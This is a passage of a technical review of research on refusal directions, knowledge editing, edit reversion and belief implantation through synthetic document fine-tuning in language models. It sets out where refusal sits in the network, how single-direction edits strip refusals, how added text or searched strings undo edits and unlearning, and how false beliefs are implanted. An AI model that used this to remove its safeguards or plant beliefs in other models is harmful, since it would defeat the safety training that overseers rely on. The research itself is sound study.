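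Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. Layers 8–11 restored the most refusals of any single block, 13, followed by layers 20–23 with 11. Starting from layers 8–11, they added the other blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most. The count rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block. That fall could be chance, since the models' answers involved random sampling. But some falls in the smaller tests were proportionally larger, such as from 24 to 19 out of 30, so the blocks' effects may not simply add up.

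The paper emphasises that layers 8–11 came first in all six of its original searches, but two of those results depended on a tie-break based on other safe answers. In one search no single block restored any refusals, and in the other five blocks tied. One pair of models was also poorly matched, because the safety-trained Llama model came from a version with general assistant training and its counterpart did not.

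*Tripwire* (2026) places the neurons it links to refusal somewhat later, mostly in layers 12–16 of two Llama models and 15–21 of Qwen2.5 7B. The two results may be compatible, since a weight change in one layer can affect activity most clearly several layers later. Both suggest that refusal is concentrated towards the middle of the network, but the steady rise as blocks were added is hard to reconcile with a single layer controlling refusal.

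### Directions and subspaces

Other studies measure hidden states instead of weights. In Llama 3 8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers often estimate the refusal direction by taking the average hidden state for requests the model refuses and subtracting the average for similar requests it answers. If hidden states had only three numbers, averages of (5, 2, 1) for refused requests and (1, 2, 1) for answered ones would give the direction (4, 0, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

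A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining one or more directions. One direction gives a line, and two different ones give a plane. Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0, so even 0.5 indicates considerable overlap.

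Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used these tools in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* to compare pretrained models with their post-trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training barely changed where causal tracing located facts or the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it did change the refusal direction. Adding the post-trained model's refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8. In a version post-trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, the pretrained direction still produced 85 refusals, so the size of the change depends on the training.

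A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared this with refusal for safety, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of someone who does. The other two were similar questions that the model should answer. The researchers tested three assistant models and a further-trained version of each.

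The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most closely aligned. The paper also reports that each has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a shared direction, but this follows from the cosine by trigonometry, so it adds no new information.

In a separate test, a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the hidden state also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two types of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers, where the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and the safety-specific part favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". An edit that weakens the shared direction could therefore make a model less safe and more likely to invent answers, although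 Son and colleagues did not test such an edit. Their prompts were also unusually clear-cut, since they kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

### How many directions carry refusal

Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough to account for refusal. *Minionese* (2026) traces the dispute to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction controlled refusal in the models they studied. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that could control it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and found that the harm signal can persist when a deceptive prompt suppresses the refusal.

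Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a partial reconciliation. They estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, unclear questions and tasks the model can't perform, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. Pushing the hidden state along any of the 11 made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model raised a moral objection or expressed confusion.

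At the strongest settings, the models refused nearly everything, which would make any set of directions look alike, but the pattern was similar at weaker settings. Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break the hidden states into simpler features. They found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few.

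The number of directions needed to account for refusal may also depend on model size. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction was enough in small Qwen models but not in those with 8 billion weights or more. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that a one-direction change to a 320-billion-parameter model cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks but did not eliminate them. The number therefore also depends on whether the goal is to reduce refusals greatly or to remove them completely.

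Refusal covers many kinds of request and draws on weights in many layers, but much of it depends on a few directions. Many layers can contribute to one direction because each adds to the same hidden state. The earlier prediction that a rank-one edit to a disposition must be either local or damaging assumed an edit keyed to a particular phrase. But requests with no words in common may still produce the same internal signal, and an edit that acts on this signal could affect them all.

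A disposition can depend on a few directions without having its own separate set of weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions of the weight changes that alignment training had made in five models. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. This part preserved more of the mathematical improvement than a random part of equal size, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. The model seems to learn easily along these directions in general, so protecting them would also restrict useful learning.

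### Locating a behaviour and editing it

As noted earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating a pretrained fact in a model does not help in choosing where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J had learned, ran causal tracing on each, and applied ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero.

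The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's edit success averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers to explain. But tracing also added little for paraphrase and locality scores, for other editing methods, and for edits that erased or strengthened a fact. In the most favourable case, it explained about 3% more of the variation.

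Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contributed, although attention heads can sometimes restore an old fact. An editor needs to know where a change would alter the answer. Causal tracing does not measure this, and edits in many places may work.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same gap for truthfulness, which is closer to a disposition. They studied Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned model with 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each head's activity to find the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple intervention on these heads made the model more truthful than the same intervention on random heads, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in those 16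 heads.

The difference largely disappeared when they optimized a small change for each set of heads. Changing 16 random heads then often worked as well as changing the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. For five of them, changing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had ranked highly on the probes. These results all come from one set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, so they don't establish that changing one head makes a model honest in general.

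The same objection is weaker for the refusal transplants, because Zong and colleagues copied weights that safety training had already produced instead of optimising new ones for each site. Their results indicate which of the changes from safety training can restore refusals, but a different change at another layer might also restore them.

### Honesty and other values

Honesty doesn't follow the pattern of refusal closely. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked well on others, such as logic or the plots of novels. But nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is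 chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists. But pushing the hidden state along that direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference. A direction that detects falsehood across many situations may therefore be a poor target for an edit.

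Post-training seems to be part of the reason that probes trained on other kinds of truth work less well on sycophantic lies. These probes scored 0.74 on such lies in the pretrained 70B model and 0.62 in the post-trained one. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that the truth direction barely moves, because they tested only simple factual statements.

The arrangement also varies between models and situations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training models to give wrong answers produced a nearly one-dimensional difference in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but a widely distributed one in Gemma 2 models. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), the direction that separates true from false statements rotated in the middle layers when the model was told to lie. An edit based on the direction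 found in honest conversations could therefore miss its target when the model is lying.

There is less evidence on other values. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to pick out attention heads associated with honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, but Wang and Veitch's results are a reason not to assume these are the best heads to edit.

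## Tests of edited facts: returning answers and missing consequences

An edited model can pass all three standard tests and still give the old answer in a slightly different conversation. It can also give the new answer without changing its answers about the consequences. Nearly all the tests of these two failures use edits that contradict pretrained facts, even when the model tested is an assistant, so the results don't show how well an edit would hold up against a trained disposition.

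### Old answers that return

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but goes back to Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

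They tried three kinds of added text:

- a summary of up to three sentences from Wikipedia about the old answer
- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that asks whether the old fact is true

The tests covered seven editing methods on the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, except for MEND on the 14B model. PMET and r-ROME are later locate-then-edit methods. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 on CounterFact facts, and the last three columns show how often the old answer returned.

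| Method | Edit success | Locality | After a summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 52 | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 98 | 48 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 100 | 85 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 86 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 95 | 90 | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| r-ROME | 97 | 87 | 55 | 64 | 40 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 89 | 73 | 68 | 35 |

AlphaEdit succeeded on every edit, yet the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after a summary. Xie and colleagues kept a test prompt only if it had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these rates do not estimate how often an ordinary conversation would undo an edit. The AlphaEdit result does show that prompts which undo one method's edits often undo another's. The selection inflates the rates for ROME, MEMIT and MEND most, because their own failures determined which prompts were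 kept.

On Llama 3, the old answer tended to return most often after a summary with the methods that disturbed neighbouring facts least. The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5 14B, where fine-tuning had a locality score of 28% and a return rate of 45%, while MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit all scored above 90% on locality and had return rates of 73% to 76%. An edit that disturbs neighbouring facts less may leave more of the old fact in place. But the pattern is not reliable, because on Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT combined high locality with the lowest return rate of all.

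The added text can also make an edit fail without restoring the old answer. After AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5 7B on zsRE facts, added text that repeated the old answer made that answer more probable than the new one in 65.8% of cases, but the model produced it in only 27.5%. In at least 38% of cases, then, the model gave neither the old answer nor the new one.

### How the old answer gets through

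To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran edited models on the plain prompt and on the longer one, then copied hidden states from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In the early layers, copying the state at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less probable. In the later layers, copying the state at the last token of the whole prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

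The early effect concerns enrichment, in which the first layers gather information about a subject at the last token of its name. Xie and colleagues examined it with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. With the added text, the new answer was less probable in roughly layers 5 to 15 but still ranked above the old one, so the added text weakened the edit in those layers without restoring the old fact.

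The overlap formula suggests why the old answer can return when a paragraph about it comes before the prompt. Text placed before a name changes the hidden state at the name, so the key no longer exactly matches the one used in the edit, and the edit has less effect. ROME guards against this by averaging its key over short random texts, but those texts don't resemble a paragraph about the old answer.

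The later effect comes from attention. At the last token of the prompt, feed-forward layers lowered the probability of the old answer, while a few late attention layers raised it. When Xie and colleagues set the output of those attention layers to zero, the old answer no longer became more probable than the new one.

They then looked for the individual heads responsible and switched off every head whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama 3 after ROME edits, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. Across the three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 points but always stayed above the new answer's, so these heads explain a good part of the reversion but not all of it.

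Each attention head writes its output through a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions. Xie and colleagues ranked these directions by how much they contributed to the old answer. In one head in layer 27 of Llama 3, the top tenth of the directions placed the old answer among the five most likely tokens in 72% of cases, and the new answer in 4%. This gap is partly due to selection, because they chose the directions that contributed most to the old answer. Removing the directions is a better test, and it lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

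ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward weights, so they left these heads unchanged. This experiment shows that later, unedited parts of the network can counteract a rank-one edit, which can't be determined from the algebra of the edit.

It is less clear whether the heads recall the old fact or copy it from the prompt. All three kinds of added text name or describe the old answer, and attention heads can copy a name from earlier in a prompt. A useful control would be to add a summary of a third politician and check whether the model then names that person as president, but Xie and colleagues don't report this test.

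Their experiment on unlearning, which means training a model to forget, is less open to this objection. They trained Llama 3.2 3B until it declined to answer questions about chosen subjects, then searched for a string of characters that made it answer again. The string does not have to contain the answer, though the search may have found strings that hint at it. Late attention heads were active here too, and removing the top tenth of their directions cut the probability of the forgotten answer from 54% to 29%. The test covered only 50 questions.

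Changing the form of the question can expose a similar gap. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term "surface compliance" for a model that writes the new answer when asked but doesn't choose it in a multiple-choice test. An edit may also depend on a particular context. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), models edited with passages of running text recalled a fact poorly when the prompt left out the sentences that had preceded it. Restoring those sentences recovered much of the recall, especially for facts late in the passage. Researchers have also measured how deeply a model holds an edited fact by comparing local edits with synthetic document fine-tuning.

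### Uncertainty after a single edit

An edit can also make answers less stable without bringing back the old answer. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model edited to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The edit worked, and the locality score for a question about his teammate Steph Curry was perfect. But before the edit, the model said that the Golden State Warriors were Curry's only team, and afterwards it credited him with a championship at the Toronto Raptors. Standard scoring typically checks only the first token of an answer, and both answers about Curry began with "The Golden State Warriors".

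Their alternative measure rewords a question several times and samples several answers to each wording. It averages two quantities, the variation among answers to the same wording and the drift in meaning from one wording to another. The result is a relative change:

ΔU = (uncertainty after the edit − uncertainty before) / uncertainty before

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit raised uncertainty in every combination of model and dataset that Gu and colleagues tested, by 12% to 86%. On Llama 3 8B with zsRE facts, the increases were 44% for ROME, 42% for MEMIT and 31% for AlphaEdit.

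Some increase in uncertainty is unsurprising, since a model trained on a fact thousands of times should answer more steadily than one that has just been given the opposite. IKE puts the new fact and some demonstrations in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, although Gu and colleagues list it among the methods that change weights. It still raised uncertainty by 16% to 79% on Llama 3, so damage to the weights can't be the whole explanation. A conflict between new and old information may be enough.

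Gu and colleagues also asked people to score answers to 20 edited questions and related ones, from 0 to 5. Scores fell after editing with all three methods, by an average of 0.43 points for AlphaEdit, 0.60 for ROME and 0.68 for MEMIT. MEMIT therefore lowered scores the most, although ROME increased uncertainty the most. ROME's final scores were the lowest, but they had also been the lowest before editing.

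In another experiment, Gu and colleagues modified ROME to penalise any overlap between the edit and the keys of five unrelated subjects. ROME normally needs about 25 optimisation steps, but it needed hundreds as the penalty grew, and failed to finish within 1,000 once the penalty was strong enough. They conclude that such edits inevitably disturb unrelated keys. That is not always true, because a key with no overlap receives none of the change, but zero overlap must be rare in a real model. They also calculate that AlphaEdit fully protects fewer than 20 directions out of more than 10,000, which would help to explain why its locality score falls despite its guarantee.

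### Edits in models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an edited fact can clash with other information at each step. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied this in models that take images and text. In one case, the prompt contains a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the edit is meant to make the model identify it as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit appears to succeed under teacher forcing, a scoring method that supplies the target answer and checks whether the model predicts each of its tokens. When the model writes freely, it identifies the library correctly in its reasoning and rejects the edited answer.

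Their stricter measure, grounded success, counts an edit as successful only if the answer is right and the reasoning relies on the edited fact. They compared Vision-R1, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which have no built-in reasoning stage, and found three kinds of failure.

**Structural collapse.** Post-training taught Vision-R1 to separate its reasoning from its answer in a fixed format. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE edits, none of its outputs kept that format, and after GRACE edits only 0.5% did. WISE also made 68% of the outputs repetitive or garbled. This is spillover, because changing a single fact disabled a trained behaviour. It is closer to damage than to a conflict, since the edited fact had no bearing on the format.

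In **cognitive dissonance**, the model's reasoning mentions the edited fact but follows the image instead. This is easiest to see with IKE, which supplies the fact in the prompt and mostly preserves the format. IKE's grounded success rate on new photographs of the same subject was 57.2% when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it contradicted the edit. On LLaVA, the rates were 99.7% and 92.3%.

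Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, but Qwen2.5-VL has no built-in reasoning stage, and its rate with IKE still fell from 23.7% to 6.1%. Better image recognition could produce the same resistance. The LoRA results better support the reasoning explanation, because LoRA dropped 30 points with contradictory images on Vision-R1 and only about 5 on each of the other two models.

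In **shallow internalisation**, the edit works only for the original question. On Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE's grounded success rate was 91.2% for that question, 0.2% for a rewording and 0.3% for a different photograph of the same subject. LoRA stayed above 92% on all three, but it was one of the methods that destroyed Vision-R1's format.

CRANE retrieves a relevant fact from a store instead of editing weights for each new fact. It first trains the model to follow retrieved facts even when they contradict the image. It reached 96.9% on contradictory images, but it kept irrelevant edits out of its answers about other images in only 68.1% of cases, partly because it sometimes retrieved the wrong fact.

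The failure rates may not apply to text-only reasoning models, because these edits contradict evidence in the prompt as well as what the model learned in pretraining. The study also leaves out ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

### Six tests of an edit's consequences

The second main weakness of edited facts is that the model often doesn't update other facts that follow from them. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set, RippleEdits, to measure this. One example gives the musician Prince, whose real sister is Tyka Nelson, a false sibling named Nicholas Carminowe.

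| Criterion | Question | Right result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe |
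| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

The first four criteria test changes that should follow from the edit, and the last two test for spillover. Compositionality I tests a further fact about the new answer, while Compositionality II reaches the edited subject through something else, in this case Prince's record label.

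Cohen and colleagues edited 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, and asked roughly 19 to 27 questions about each edit. They counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy on models from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but logical generalisation was much harder, especially for popular subjects. There, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because the model knows more about them that an edit would have to change.

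Starting the question with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored an average of 29 points higher on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA than editing its weights with ROME. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but changing its weights didn't have the same effect.

When a consequence of an edit was missing, the edit had usually disturbed the related fact without replacing it correctly. Among 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model reverted to its original answer in 20.5%, avoided answering (with phrases such as "a mystery") in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

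### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models and methods have not removed the problem. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistant version of Llama 3 8B on the popular subset of RippleEdits. MEMIT succeeded on 99.8% of the edits but scored 18.6% on logical generalisation, compared with 23.7% for LoRA. In the paper's example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president still names Jill Biden as first lady.

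ChainEdit works out the consequences before editing and then edits them in as well:

1. It searches Wikidata, a large public database of facts, for regular patterns, such as a person's mother usually being the spouse of their father.
2. It asks the model which of these rules hold generally and keeps those.
3. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, it asks the model who Carol's spouse is. If the answer is Mary, it adds the fact that Alice's mother is Mary.
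4. It edits all of these facts together.

With this procedure, MEMIT's score for logical generalisation rose to 58.7%, while its edit success fell to 90.0%. A variant of MEMIT designed for several facts about one subject scored 61.5% for logical generalisation and kept edit success at 98.2%. ChainEdit writes the consequences in separately, so the model is still not inferring them from the edited fact, and about four in ten answers remain wrong.

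Some of those errors may come from the test. Dong and colleagues point out that its questions rely on facts from Wikidata that a model may not have learned. Suppose an edit moves a person to a new university, and the test includes a question about which city the person is now in. A model that places the university in the wrong city will fail, even if it reasons correctly from the edit.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both wanted and unwanted changes after editing GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, PMET, AlphaEdit and GLAME, which draws on a database of related facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. Of all the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% were right before the edit and wrong after it.

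The first figure looks much better than MEMIT's 18.6%, but it covers all the related facts that an edit should change, while the 18.6% covers only logical generalisation, one of the hardest kinds. In their main comparison, Huang, Liu and colleagues used every method to edit the related facts too. MEMIT then scored 58.3% on logical generalisation with Llama 3, almost the same as Dong and colleagues found with ChainEdit.

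### Gradient similarity

Why do some consequences follow and others not? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that it depends on whether a model uses the same weights for both facts. The gradient of a fact is a list of numbers, one per weight, which shows how much a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of the answer. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients:

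similarity = cos(g₁, g₂)

Suppose a model has only two weights and the edited fact has the gradient (3, 4). A related fact with the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the edited fact, so a small step along the edited fact's gradient makes both answers more probable. A fact with the gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so the same step leaves the probability of its answer almost unchanged.

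This idea is close to the overlap between keys. For one feed-forward matrix and one token, a fact's gradient is the product of two parts, its key k and a vector u that shows how the answer's probability responds to the layer's output. The similarity then splits into two factors:

cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(k₁, k₂) × cos(u₁, u₂)

Two facts will therefore change together if the model looks them up with similar keys and similar output changes favour their answers. The equation is only a guide, because a real prompt has many tokens and a model has many layers.

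Qin and colleagues found that gradient similarity correlated, at up to 0.85, with how well ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B carried over to their consequences on RippleEdits. However, the results fell into two clusters, which they think represent successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the gap between the clusters instead of a steady relationship within each one. Qin and colleagues also stress that they have not shown that similarity causes the consequences to follow.

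Their failure cases show that the model's internal similarities need not match logic. They consider an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited model still answers "Syria". The gradients of the statement and its negation are very similar, so the edit raises the probability of the same answer in both.
- Asked what language he speaks, the model may answer "Syria" again instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer is closer to that of the edit than the gradient for the right one is.
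- With the bilingual model Baichuan, an edit in one language had little effect in the other. Most similarities between the two were near zero.

Similarity predicts where a change will spread, whether or not it should spread there. Qin and colleagues' abstract links all three failures to very low similarity, but in their measurements similarity was high for negation. The two factors above would explain this pattern. A sentence and its negation contain the same name, so their keys at that name are nearly the same, while a name in Chinese characters probably has a different key from the same name in English.

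### Spillover around the edited fact

Gradient similarity predicted spillover less well. For the two RippleEdits criteria that test whether facts stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between similarity and the change in the answer's probability. Huang, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related measure of how facts change together, which tracked wanted changes more clearly than unwanted ones.

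Closeness of keys predicted damage better. The closer the keys of the surrounding facts were to the edited key, the more often those facts became wrong, and facts in densely packed groups were the most vulnerable. Wanted changes, however, were most common at moderate closeness. One matrix can't easily supply different new answers for two almost identical keys. These results come from comparing naturally occurring facts, so other differences between the facts could contribute.

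AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted change of the five methods, 71.2%, even though it does well on CounterFact's locality score. CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects, such as another basketball player, whereas this test also covers facts about the edited subject that should stay fixed, such as the player's nationality. Much of the change carries over to every question that names the edited subject, and AlphaEdit's general Wikipedia sample does not specifically prevent this.

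Spillover also reaches subjects with no factual connection to the edit. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), edits mainly affected facts that the model represented similarly to the edited one, and even the best existing method severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. Wang, Gu and colleagues use "ripple effect" only for these unwanted changes, so a lower ripple effect is good in their paper. It may be bad in Cohen and colleagues' paper, where the term mostly means changes that an edit should produce.

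Planning all the changes in advance can reduce both problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues propose a method that sets the targets for related facts jointly, limits changes near the facts it should preserve, and declines edits that look unlikely to work. On Llama 3, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. It declined 3.7% of the requested edits, and its edit success was 96.2%, three points below AlphaEdit's. It kept its advantage when the researchers made it apply every edit, and when they let AlphaEdit decline the same share.

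Such a method needs a list of what should change, and logic doesn't always determine what belongs on it. Dong and colleagues note that if an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could become the other's, depending on who adopted whom. RippleEdits has the same ambiguity. In one example, Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is, but one of the rules they used to generate questions infers a person's mother from their sibling's.

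## A comparison of local edits with training on many documents

Locate-then-edit methods write a new answer at a chosen place in the network. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains the model on thousands of generated texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Believe It or Not*. Most of the false claims they used contradict facts learned in pretraining, and only a few later studies have tried synthetic document fine-tuning on values.

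### Belief depth and the experiment

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts:

- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the fact when told to scrutinise it or when someone argues against it.
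- **Internal representation:** the model's hidden states for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements.

They wrote 24 facts and sorted them by how plausible a model would find them.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 |
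| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. Facts in the last group barely conflict with pretraining, and the unedited model often treated them as plausible. The paper's description of one of them, an attack on Minnesota legislators in June 2025, broadly matches a real event. The other three groups are therefore better tests of whether a method can override old knowledge.

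One egregious fact is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. In the cake version, bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar to the batter. They then implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model, in three ways:

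1. **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one.
2. **AlphaEdit.** They split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one, for example by changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350 °F to 450 °F.
3. **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained on them with LoRA.

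### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with questions that did not state the implanted fact. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and asked it about safety procedures in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several assumptions. One was a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each response better fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

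Prompting and document training both led the model to use the implanted facts widely, although less reliably for egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. For example, one subtle implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the document-trained model said it should and cited the invented research, while the AlphaEdit model weighed both options without mentioning the research.

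The Fermi estimates are harder to interpret. When asked for the tuition revenue of degrees that combine psychology and finance, the document-trained model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the false theory as a reason for demand, but its total was almost the same as the AlphaEdit model's. Because Slocum and colleagues score the estimate and the reasoning together, a model may get credit for mentioning a fact that barely affects its answer.

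AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without making the rest consistent with it. The overlap formula offers one possible explanation. An edit keyed to a phrase about cake temperatures has little effect on the model's answer to a question about maintenance budgets unless the model produces a similar key while working out that answer. Document training, by contrast, trains the weights on text about many subjects that the claim affects.

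Slocum and colleagues varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Greater variety hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved generality.

They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with what it already knows. Varied documents could also cover more of the situations in the tests, much as ChainEdit writes consequences in separately. But coverage can't easily explain why the model gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, since all the documents were in English.

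### Scrutiny and debate

Prompted and document-trained models responded differently when challenged. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, belief in the false fact fell only slightly in the document-trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. The researchers also asked models to find errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns.

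Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. In the debate, the document-trained model kept defending its false claim that the amendment had passed 52–48, and attributed the result to high rural turnout. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic". The AlphaEdit model gave the true result as soon as the researchers told it to doubt its training.

Document training was less robust for egregiously false claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A single yes-or-no measure of belief would not detect this inconsistency.

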